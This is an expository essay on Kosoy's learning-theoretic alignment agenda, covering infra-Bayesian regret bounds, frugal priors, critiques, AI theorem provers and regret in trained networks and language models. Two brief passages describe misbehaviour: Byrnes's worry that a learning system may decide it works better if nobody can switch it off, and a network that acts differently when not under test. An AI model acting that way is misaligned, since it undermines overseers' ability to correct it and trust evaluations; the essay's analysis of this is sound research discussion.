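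With an accurate prior, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. The prior didn't need to be very accurate. Pulling the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 minus 10 times the probability that the world is risky, and pulling the other arm is worth 0.3, so a Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays better avoids it as soon as it puts that probability above 4 percent. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that nobody has to estimate that probability for it.

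The drawback appears in the mostly safe worlds, where the agent's median regret was 39.6 against 0.4. It found the lower-reward arm and stayed with it for almost the whole run, losing 0.4 a round. Pulling that arm reveals nothing about whether the other one is dangerous, so a longer run would not have changed its choice. Its regret would have been the same if only one world in a million had been risky.

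This is why Aryal and colleagues concede that their regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Their benchmark is stricter than the maximin value used in infra-Bayesian theorems. In the bandit with changing probabilities, the agent earns at least the maximin value of 0.4 every round, so its regret against that value is zero. Both results are correct, but the second gives little assurance to a user who wants the agent to choose the better arm.

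The dangerous arm is also a milder problem than a true trap, such as wrecking a plant, from which an agent could not recover. After a catastrophe, the Bayesian agent can switch to the other arm and keep earning rewards.

### A prior that is rich and cheap

The program handles only a small number of hypotheses and outcomes, and its actions don't change the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues list large hypothesis classes, continuous states and learned approximations as open problems, and say that work on multi-step decisions has begun. A faster computer alone would not solve these problems, because the theory does not yet specify what a capable agent should initially believe.

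A "prior" is the set of hypotheses an agent starts with, along with the weight it gives to each. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks for a "frugal universal prior", which would have four properties:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- An agent can find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a feasible amount of time.
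- If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true, with a good regret bound.

Existing priors have some of these properties but not all. AIXI's prior is rich enough, since it includes every computer program, but no computer could run AIXI. Limiting the programs' running time typically produces an agent that a computer could run in principle but not in practice. Efficient algorithms exist for worlds with few states, but their priors exclude traps, usually give no preference to simple hypotheses, and cannot describe anything as complicated as a city.

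Simulating a world is also much easier than knowing what to do in it. A computer may be able to quickly simulate a world whose state an agent sees only in part, but finding a nearly optimal policy for such worlds is PSPACE-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

Kosoy's main hope is to describe worlds as combinations of parts. A hundred objects with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, far too many for an algorithm that learns about every joint state separately. If the objects don't affect each other, an agent can learn about each one separately, which leaves only 1,000 object states to learn about. Real objects do affect each other, so the difficulty is finding a language that allows enough interaction to be realistic without making planning infeasible. Another difficulty is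 that a short description doesn't guarantee fast learning, as the password game shows.

Kosoy lists three candidates for such a language. "Compositional polytope-MDPs" can put separate parts side by side and nest quick processes inside slower ones. An agent can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, but the 2023 overview lists regret bounds for learning these worlds as future work. "String machines" build models from diagrams of connected components. In their full form they can express any computer program, so researchers would have to restrict them. "Infra-Bayesian logic" combines logical statements with imprecise probabilities, but its most promising version is not yet fully defined.

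Around the end of 2024, Kosoy wrote a review of the overview in which she reported interesting preliminary results but said the problem was still very much open. The first of these results became the 2025 paper on ambiguous online learning. Researchers she mentored have produced other work, including a way to account for running time in string machines.

She also thinks it plausible that modern neural networks already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning would be another way to find that prior. She gives this route a lower priority because many academics already work on it and because a breakthrough might help companies build more capable AI before anyone can align it.

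### The plan and the people

The overview, published in April 2023, sets out a plan on the assumption that physicalist superimitation is the right approach:

1. Develop the theory of agents until it has fairly good answers to the main problems, including limited computation, traps, imprecise models and bridge rules.
2. Turn superimitation from an informal idea into a rigorous toy model, then replace the toy model's unrealistic assumptions one by one.
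3. Answer the questions that mathematics cannot, such as those about human psychology, where the design or the guarantee depends on them.
4. Build the system.

In the second step, the first toy models could assume unlimited computing power. Later ones would have to run in polynomial time, measured first by the number of states in each hypothesis and eventually by the length of its description. The next stage is a model that people could conceivably build under ideal conditions. In Kosoy's example, all other work on AI capabilities stops and developers have 100 years to get the system running.

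The last step could also take several forms. At best, engineers would formally verify that the production code meets the guarantee. At worst, they would build something only loosely based on the model and use the theory to argue that the differences don't matter. The safety case would then rest on that argument, and the regret bound would be part of the background rather than a direct premise.

Kosoy puts the theory first because she thinks any aspect of intelligence that researchers don't understand will cause one of two problems. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect people from other AI systems, and an AI that has it without anyone knowing why or how is probably misaligned.

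Kosoy and Appel at CORAL are responsible for most of this plan. In the unsuccessful funding request mentioned earlier, which was online by March 2026, Kosoy says the roughly $400,000 they had spent in a year came from the British government's research agency ARIA, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. CORAL's stated priorities are learning theory for worlds made of parts, metacognitive agents and situations with several agents.

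Kosoy's attempts to recruit researchers include an advertisement for a mathematician in April 2022, a research prize in September 2022, a mentoring track in October 2023 and a proposed mentorship programme in February 2025. In the 2023 overview, she argues that her project, at least, would benefit from more researchers because it has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. In her later review, she says that the number of competent researchers is still the bottleneck.

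### Whether it can arrive in time

Kosoy was fairly optimistic in 2023 that the agenda would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would come soon enough. Most of the work was still to be done. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, she favours a strategy whose first step is to stop, as far as possible, all AI capabilities work outside a careful process that puts theory first. No general stop has happened, so researchers following the plan are competing with companies that don't wait for the theory.

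Even a finished design might be slower or less capable than its rivals. Kosoy names three possible causes: the unusual form of the AI's goals, the adjustments to its prior that help it avoid traps, and further adjustments for calculations with side effects. She says the disadvantage might be small, or researchers might prove that a large one is unavoidable. A company that could get the same work from a cheaper system would have a strong commercial reason to use it.

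Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the approach can produce a capable agent without first solving the problems it hopes to avoid. He expects an algorithm that only adjusts the weights of a list of hypotheses to fall far short of people in the ways that matter. Inventing a new concept is, in his view, more like playing a difficult game, because a thinker tries one idea after another and often learns only much later which were worth pursuing. A system that helped to invent microscopes, for example, might need to notice a link between lenses and some branch of mathematics, set a temporary goal of learning that mathematics, and plan how to do it.

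Byrnes argues that a system which learns to think in this way is dangerous by default. It might work out that it could understand its subject better if nobody could switch it off. If Byrnes is right, building a rich prior is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

Kosoy agrees that a capable agent has to learn how to think, and says her work on metacognitive agents is meant to formalise this. But she denies assuming any particular kind of algorithm. She thinks that any reasonable learning algorithm, whatever happens inside it, must achieve low regret on average over some natural prior, and that theorists can't yet say which prior that is for deep learning. She also says her framework already represents the danger, as harmful hypotheses within the prior.

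This answers the objection that the framework leaves no room for the problem. It does not answer the objection that the problem is hard, because there is still no proof that a metacognitive agent will avoid forming harmful goals while it learns to think. Byrnes also suspected that infra-Bayesian methods might take too much computation in practice. Kosoy replied that she saw no reason to think them worse than the alternative he preferred, and that efficient algorithms existed for some simple cases. She and Pathak later found an efficient algorithm for one class of bandits and showed that most wider classes are NP-hard, which gives some support to both her view and Byrnes's.

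David Matolcsi's *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (February 2023) assesses progress on some of the agenda's questions and criticises infra-Bayesian physicalism. Two months later, in a comment on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, the LessWrong edition of Kosoy's overview, he wrote that a summary of the agenda's goals had been "sorely missing until now". Kosoy says in the overview that most of the earlier writing was so technical that people couldn't see what it was for. She has since called the monotonicity principle by far the biggest problem with physicalism and proposed the solution described earlier. Matolcsi's review also predates the 2025 regret bound, the agenda's strongest result.

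Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, offers a different defence on the same page. He thinks provably aligned AI is the right goal and that a competent civilisation would pursue it. But he considers it far more likely that the theory will help in smaller ways, by revealing unnoticed dangers or supplying parts that developers can use in other designs. Though this is a plausible case for funding the research, it doesn't help anyone who needs a regret bound as a premise, because the theorem doesn't automatically cover another design that uses some of the same parts.

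### What AI-written proofs change

Another reader on that page thought the agenda less promising than plans to automate alignment research. A third replied that Kosoy's problems might be among the main things the automated researchers would work on. This was speculation at the time, but AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems.

In November 2026, a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture states, roughly, that every low-degree polynomial of a certain kind has at least one variable that noticeably influences its value. Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown that the conjecture implies quantum computers have at most a limited advantage over ordinary ones for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.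 PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that long-standing open problems in his field and across mathematics were "dropping like flies". He had cared about this conjecture for years and had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

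If Kosoy's shortage is of people who can prove difficult theorems, such systems could relieve much of it. Her problems can be worked on in parallel, which suits a large number of AI agents. But before PSI's system started, people had already found a precise statement and shown why it mattered. Many of the agenda's problems have not reached that point.

| Open problem | How ready it is for an AI prover |
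|---|---|
| Find a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows like √T in small robust worlds | Ready. A proof either way would settle it |
| Show that adding random bits to a policy doesn't raise its agency score on average | Ready, as a statement about Kosoy's toy measure |
| Prove regret bounds for compositional polytope-MDPs | Nearly ready. Somebody has to choose the form of the bound |
| Find a frugal universal prior | Partly. "Rich enough for the real world" has no formal definition |
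| Prove that physicalist agents can learn | Not ready. The definition of regret is only a proposal |
| Prove that an AI and its user will reach similar beliefs | Not ready. Physicalist agents have no general rule for updating beliefs |

Checking proofs by computer doesn't help with choosing definitions. The 2025 theorem is correct and Lean would accept its proof, but under it an agent that wrecks a plant on the first round can have no regret. A developer who commissioned thousands of verified theorems would still need somebody to read each statement and decide whether it was relevant to safety. This is harder if an AI system also wrote the definitions, because a small change in a definition can turn a strong guarantee into an empty one.

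Proving and defining can overlap, though. For decades, computer scientists have wanted to know the exponent of matrix multiplication, the number ω for which multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's system proved in October and November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4, although many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2. The AI found the right statement as well as its proof, but it was already clear what would count as an answer, and there is no comparable test for a good definition of a user's goals.

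AI provers can still help people find definitions, mostly by quickly showing which ones fail. A reader's counterexample refuted Kosoy's first conjecture about whether behaviour determines goals, and a prover could search for such counterexamples as soon as someone writes a definition. It could also work out the consequences of ten rival definitions of physicalist regret, so a researcher could compare them in a week instead of choosing one and spending a year on it.

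How much this helps a group of two depends partly on access, since PSI used a model that outsiders can't buy. It also depends on what others do with the same tools. Any company that wants more capable AI would value a theory of how to learn efficiently about worlds made of parts, and could start using it long before anyone had finished the work on traps or human goals.

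## Whether a trained neural network can meet the bound

The most capable AI systems are trained networks, and nobody has shown that any of them runs an algorithm from the agenda's theorems. A network can still have low regret, because regret depends only on the rewards a system earns, not on its design. But a safety case needs a reason to believe that regret stays below a stated limit in every environment the network may encounter. A developer might try to prove that training produces a close copy of an algorithm with a regret bound, measure the network's regret directly, or wait for a general theory of what training produces.

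### What upper and lower bounds cover

Suppose somebody trains a network on thousands of two-armed bandits, and the first arm is nearly always the better one. The network may learn to pull the first arm every time. On a bandit where the second arm is better by 0.5, its regret over a million rounds is 500,000, while UCB's is at most about 42,000. The UCB theorem doesn't cover this network, because the network doesn't compute UCB's bonuses. But the theorem does show that some policy has regret this low on every bandit, so a developer who wants a network to match it has a possible goal.

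Lower bounds apply to trained networks without further proof, because they hold for every policy. If a company claimed that its network's regret never exceeded 100 over a million rounds on any ten-armed bandit, an auditor could reject the claim without running a test, because the lower bound in that setting is about 316.

The same is true of the results about traps, such as the two-button example. Training can only provide evidence about which world is real. A network that has read the plant's manual may know which button is dangerous, but it then depends on the manual, much as Kosoy's delegating agent depends on its advisor.

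### Training a network to imitate an algorithm

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved that under certain assumptions, training can carry a regret bound over to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Here the transformer's weights stay fixed while it acts, and it learns about a new bandit from the record of its own actions and rewards in its input.

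Training has four steps:

1. Draw a large number of environments from a fixed distribution.
2. Run an algorithm in each environment for T rounds and record what happens.
3. At each point in each record, note which action an expert algorithm would take.
4. Choose the network weights that make the expert's actions most probable.

In the simplest version, the expert is the algorithm that produced the records. Lin and colleagues applied this to LinUCB, a relative of UCB for bandits in which an arm's average reward is a linear function of d known features. They used a slightly randomised version of it. With A actions and n training runs, the trained network's regret is at most of order

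$$d\sqrt{T}\,\log T + T^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}}$$

The first term is LinUCB's own regret. The second is the regret added by imperfect imitation, and it grows with 𝒩, which measures how many different networks the architecture can express. The bound fails with probability at most δ.

The bound includes the factor T² because one departure from LinUCB can affect every later round. If the network departs once in a million choices, the chance of any departure over 1,000 rounds is about 0.1 percent. But after a departure, the network's input is a record that its expert might never have produced, so the proof has to allow for the largest possible loss in every remaining round. With rewards from −1 to 1, the expected extra loss over 1,000 rounds is at most about 1. Over a million rounds, the same calculation gives a limit of a million, or 1 per round, which makes the bound almost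 useless.

The table shows what is needed to make the second term as small as the first, with d = 5 and ten actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Average imitation error allowed per round | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 570 | 9×10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10²⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 million | 10⁴² |

In practice the network learned from far less data. Lin and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer on 100,000 runs of 200 rounds each, about nine trillion times fewer than the table requires. Its regret was close to LinUCB's and lower than Thompson sampling's. This is encouraging for engineers, but a safety case that used this result would be relying on the experiment, because the proof guarantees almost nothing with that amount of data.

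The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible weights for the data, which gradient descent may not do. The debate sketch had a similar gap.

The network's guarantee is also weaker than UCB's because UCB's bound holds in every bandit in the class, whereas the network's bound is an average over the training distribution. If that average is 100 for a run of a million rounds, the network could still have a regret of a million in one bandit out of every 10,000. The theorem guarantees nothing outside the training distribution, so networks may do well or badly there. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues noticed that their networks did poorly when the rewards followed a different distribution or the runs were longer than in training. But *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained with a related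 method coped with new kinds of task.

Lee and colleagues train the network on the best action in each environment, which the designers of a simulator can look up, so their method doesn't need an expert algorithm. The network isn't told which environment it is in, so it learns how likely each action is to be the best, given the record so far. If it then draws its actions from those probabilities, it is doing Thompson sampling, even though Thompson sampling wasn't used to train it.

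The records can come from a weaker algorithm, but Lin and colleagues show that the imitation term then grows by a factor of √ℛ, where ℛ measures how much the recorded behaviour differs from the behaviour the network is learning. If the recorded algorithm picks between two arms at random, ℛ can be as large as 2^T over T rounds, which for 200 rounds can multiply the term by about 10³⁰. Adding records of the behaviour the network is learning reduces ℛ to at most 2 if they make up half of the data.

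These results cover LinUCB, Thompson sampling and an algorithm for small worlds with several steps per episode, all of which assume that one exact model is true. Extending them to the 2025 bound by direct imitation would require running E2D to produce the training data. In the ten-state world, E2D's estimator needs about 10⁷⁸ bettors. If an algorithm takes little compute, as UCB does, a developer who wants its guarantee can run it instead of training a network to imitate it.

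### Measuring regret in language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker language models. Each round, a model read the past losses of every action and gave its probability of taking each action next. The prompt didn't ask it to minimise regret. Its losses were compared with those of the best single action in hindsight, a benchmark that several known algorithms can approach in this setting whatever the losses are.

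Some loss sequences were random, and others followed a steady trend or a wave. The models also played repeated games against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. In most cases, regret seemed to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than the standard algorithms.

A finite run cannot reveal a long-run growth rate. One of the tests that Park and colleagues used fits a curve in which regret grows like t^β, where t is the number of rounds, so a β below 1 suggests that average regret will fall towards zero. In runs of 500 rounds with uniformly random losses, β was 0.85 for GPT-4o, which saw only a summary of past losses, and 0.6 for a standard algorithm called follow-the-regularized-leader. If those rates continued, cutting average regret tenfold would take the algorithm about 300 times as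 many rounds and GPT-4o about 4.6 million times as many. There is a proof that the algorithm's regret keeps growing slowly, but for GPT-4o there is only the fitted curve.

The researchers then looked for sequences that would make the models fail. GPT-4 did well when the better of two actions alternated in a fixed pattern. But when the researchers added noise to a similar pattern, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The same happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

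Both models also failed against an opponent that reacted to them. After seeing a model's probabilities, the opponent assigned a loss of 10 to the more probable action and 0 to the other. If the more probable action has probability w, the model loses 10w per round on average, while the better of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 on average. The model's regret is at least 10w − 5 per round. When w is 60 percent, that is at least 1 per round, or 500 over 500 rounds. A policy can keep its regret low against this opponent only by staying close to 50–50, as the standard algorithms do.

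Park and colleagues also offer an explanation for the good results. Suppose the training text pairs noisy evidence of what people want with the choices that are best for them. Under some further assumptions, a model that predicts such text perfectly will add up each action's past losses, add random noise and pick the action with the lowest total. This is a known algorithm with a regret bound for arbitrary losses. When they fitted this rule to GPT-4's choices, it predicted them well where GPT-4 had low regret but poorly where GPT-4 failed, which is where a safety case would most need the explanation.

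Newer models do better on related tasks, though the studies measure different things. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which lights up red 90 percent of the time and the other three 50 percent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then tries to identify the 90 percent button. The best possible strategy succeeds 67.8 percent of the time. People succeeded about 61 percent of the time, as did the best language model, GPT-5 mini.

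Letting the models reason at length before answering cut the losses from poor interpretation of evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but those from poor choice of which buttons to press for evidence by only 3.0. Every model chose its buttons less well than people did. This matters for regret because UCB's guarantee comes from the way it explores.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average normalised regret of 0.005 for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on a synthetic task with three features, and 0.021 with five. Without reasoning, the figures were 0.029 and 0.034. If 0.005 were the loss per decision in the earlier argument about catastrophe, the total loss over a million decisions would be 5,000. The probability of a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000 would then be at most 5 percent, but only for decisions drawn from the same source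 as the test.

Tests sample only some of the environments that a regret bound covers. Suppose a network fails only after it has seen a particular sequence of 40 yes-or-no observations. A million random tests would have less than a one in a million chance of including that sequence. An opponent who knew the sequence could produce it on the first try, and it could also be the cue for a network that behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Searching for failures, as Park and colleagues did, is much better than random sampling, but finds only failures that somebody thinks to look for.

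Using a language model adds more conditions to test. UCB identifies arms by number, but a language model's exploration can depend on what the options mean, which *Semantic Bandits* (2026) describes as a bias from "semantic priors". A model that explores well when the options are A, B and C might therefore neglect one with an unappealing name. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that language models can also give malformed answers, which a classical algorithm that acts directly cannot do. A larger model is not always a safer assumption either. In *TextBandit* (2025), regret stayed high for Qwen3-8B but fell quickly for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

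### Training a network to have low regret

Park and colleagues also propose training networks directly on a "regret loss". They sample batches of loss sequences, calculate the network's regret on each and give extra weight to the worst. With unlimited sequences and all the weight on the worst one, the objective becomes the network's highest possible regret, which is what a regret bound limits. Small transformers trained this way did about as well as the standard algorithms on the two kinds of sequence that GPT-4 had failed on.

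The trained network's worst-case regret is provably close to the lowest that its architecture allows. The gap shrinks like √(m/n) for a network with m parameters and n training examples. For a billion parameters, reducing √(m/n) to 0.01 takes about 10¹³ examples. The proof applies only in the limit where each example contains infinitely many loss sequences, and it assumes that training finds the best weights for those examples.

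For very small networks, the mathematics is more precise. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, study a transformer with a single simplified layer. They describe a setting of its weights that makes it choose each action a with probability

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto e^{-k L_t(a)}$$

where L_t(a) is the action's total loss so far and k is a number of order 1/√T. If k is 0.1 and one of two actions has lost 20 more than the other, the network prefers the better one by about 7 to 1. This is a known algorithm, smoothed fictitious play, with a regret bound for every sequence of losses.

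Park and Ozdaglar prove that these weights are a stationary point of the regret loss when the training losses follow a bell curve. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so training stops if it gets there. The theorem doesn't show that training will get there, or that no other weights would do better.

With a network this small, however, an engineer could read the trained weights, check that they have the right form and apply the algorithm's regret bound, regardless of how training produced them. Small deviations from the algorithm would also be tolerable. Because the network receives the losses of all actions, its mistakes don't change the information it gets, and errors add up in proportion to T instead of T². If its probabilities are always within 0.001 of the algorithm's and losses range from 0 to 1, imitation adds at most 1,000 to the regret over a million rounds, compared with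 the algorithm's own bound of about 589 for two actions.

Such a network would count as an agent built to the design, even though gradient descent produced it. The claim that these bounds are premises only for such agents therefore holds. It excludes systems for which nobody has proved what they compute, and at present that includes every large language model.

The methods available for language models are more empirical. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a model attempt a task several times, train it on the attempts with the lowest regret, and repeat. They report lower regret and a better balance between exploring and exploiting in models up to GPT-4o mini, including on tasks with different lengths and numbers of actions. They found this even though the selection could reward luck, since an attempt that commits to one of two arms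 at the start has no regret half the time. Their theoretical result again covers only a single layer in a simplified setting.

### Deep learning theory as a source of the missing prior

Kosoy suggests that deep learning may already use something like a frugal universal prior. The learner in this suggestion is the training procedure, which turns data into a network, whereas the learner in the work on transformers above is a finished network that adapts to its input. If theorists could describe which explanations training favours, they might prove a regret bound for training itself, without showing that the network copies any known algorithm.

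*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* suggests that fitting a large, flexible function by gradient descent may roughly approximate Solomonoff induction using little compute. Solomonoff induction makes predictions using AIXI's prior, which favours short programs, and no computer can run it. The post acknowledges that its argument involves a lot of hand-waving.

Even an exact preference for simplicity might not rule out harmful exceptions to a learned rule. Suppose the data fit the rule "do what the user wants". If each extra bit of description halves a rule's weight, a version with a harmful exception that takes 20 more bits to describe has about a millionth of the weight. But there are about a million strings of 20 bits, and if each described a different exception, together they would weigh as much as the original rule. Training data can eliminate exceptions that come up during training,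 but not one that depends on an event after deployment, so a theory of the prior would have to show how much weight such exceptions have.

Real training is also less orderly than a single prior implies. AISI notes that training runs with identical architectures can end in quite different solutions, with some networks memorising their data and others finding general rules. It also lists as an open question whether the noise from training on small batches is essential or just a computational convenience. A regret bound for training would have to cover these differences, or else apply only on average over runs. It would also limit losses only while training continued, so it wouldn't cover what a network did after a company froze and deployed it. This is why the debate sketch has training continue during use.

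Kosoy does not prioritise this route because many academics already work on it and because it could speed up AI capabilities. Neither reason implies that the route would fail. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she accepts that alignment researchers may reasonably work on it if they are especially well placed and have the judgement to withhold dangerous results. She also concedes that the capabilities risk may apply to other parts of her programme.

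The argument from crowding is reasonable for a group of two, who would add little to a large academic field. It is weaker as advice for the field as a whole, because a theory of deep learning could eventually support safety cases for the kind of system companies already build. The worry about capabilities is harder to dismiss, because a theory precise enough to bound a network's regret would probably also show how to train a better network with less data.
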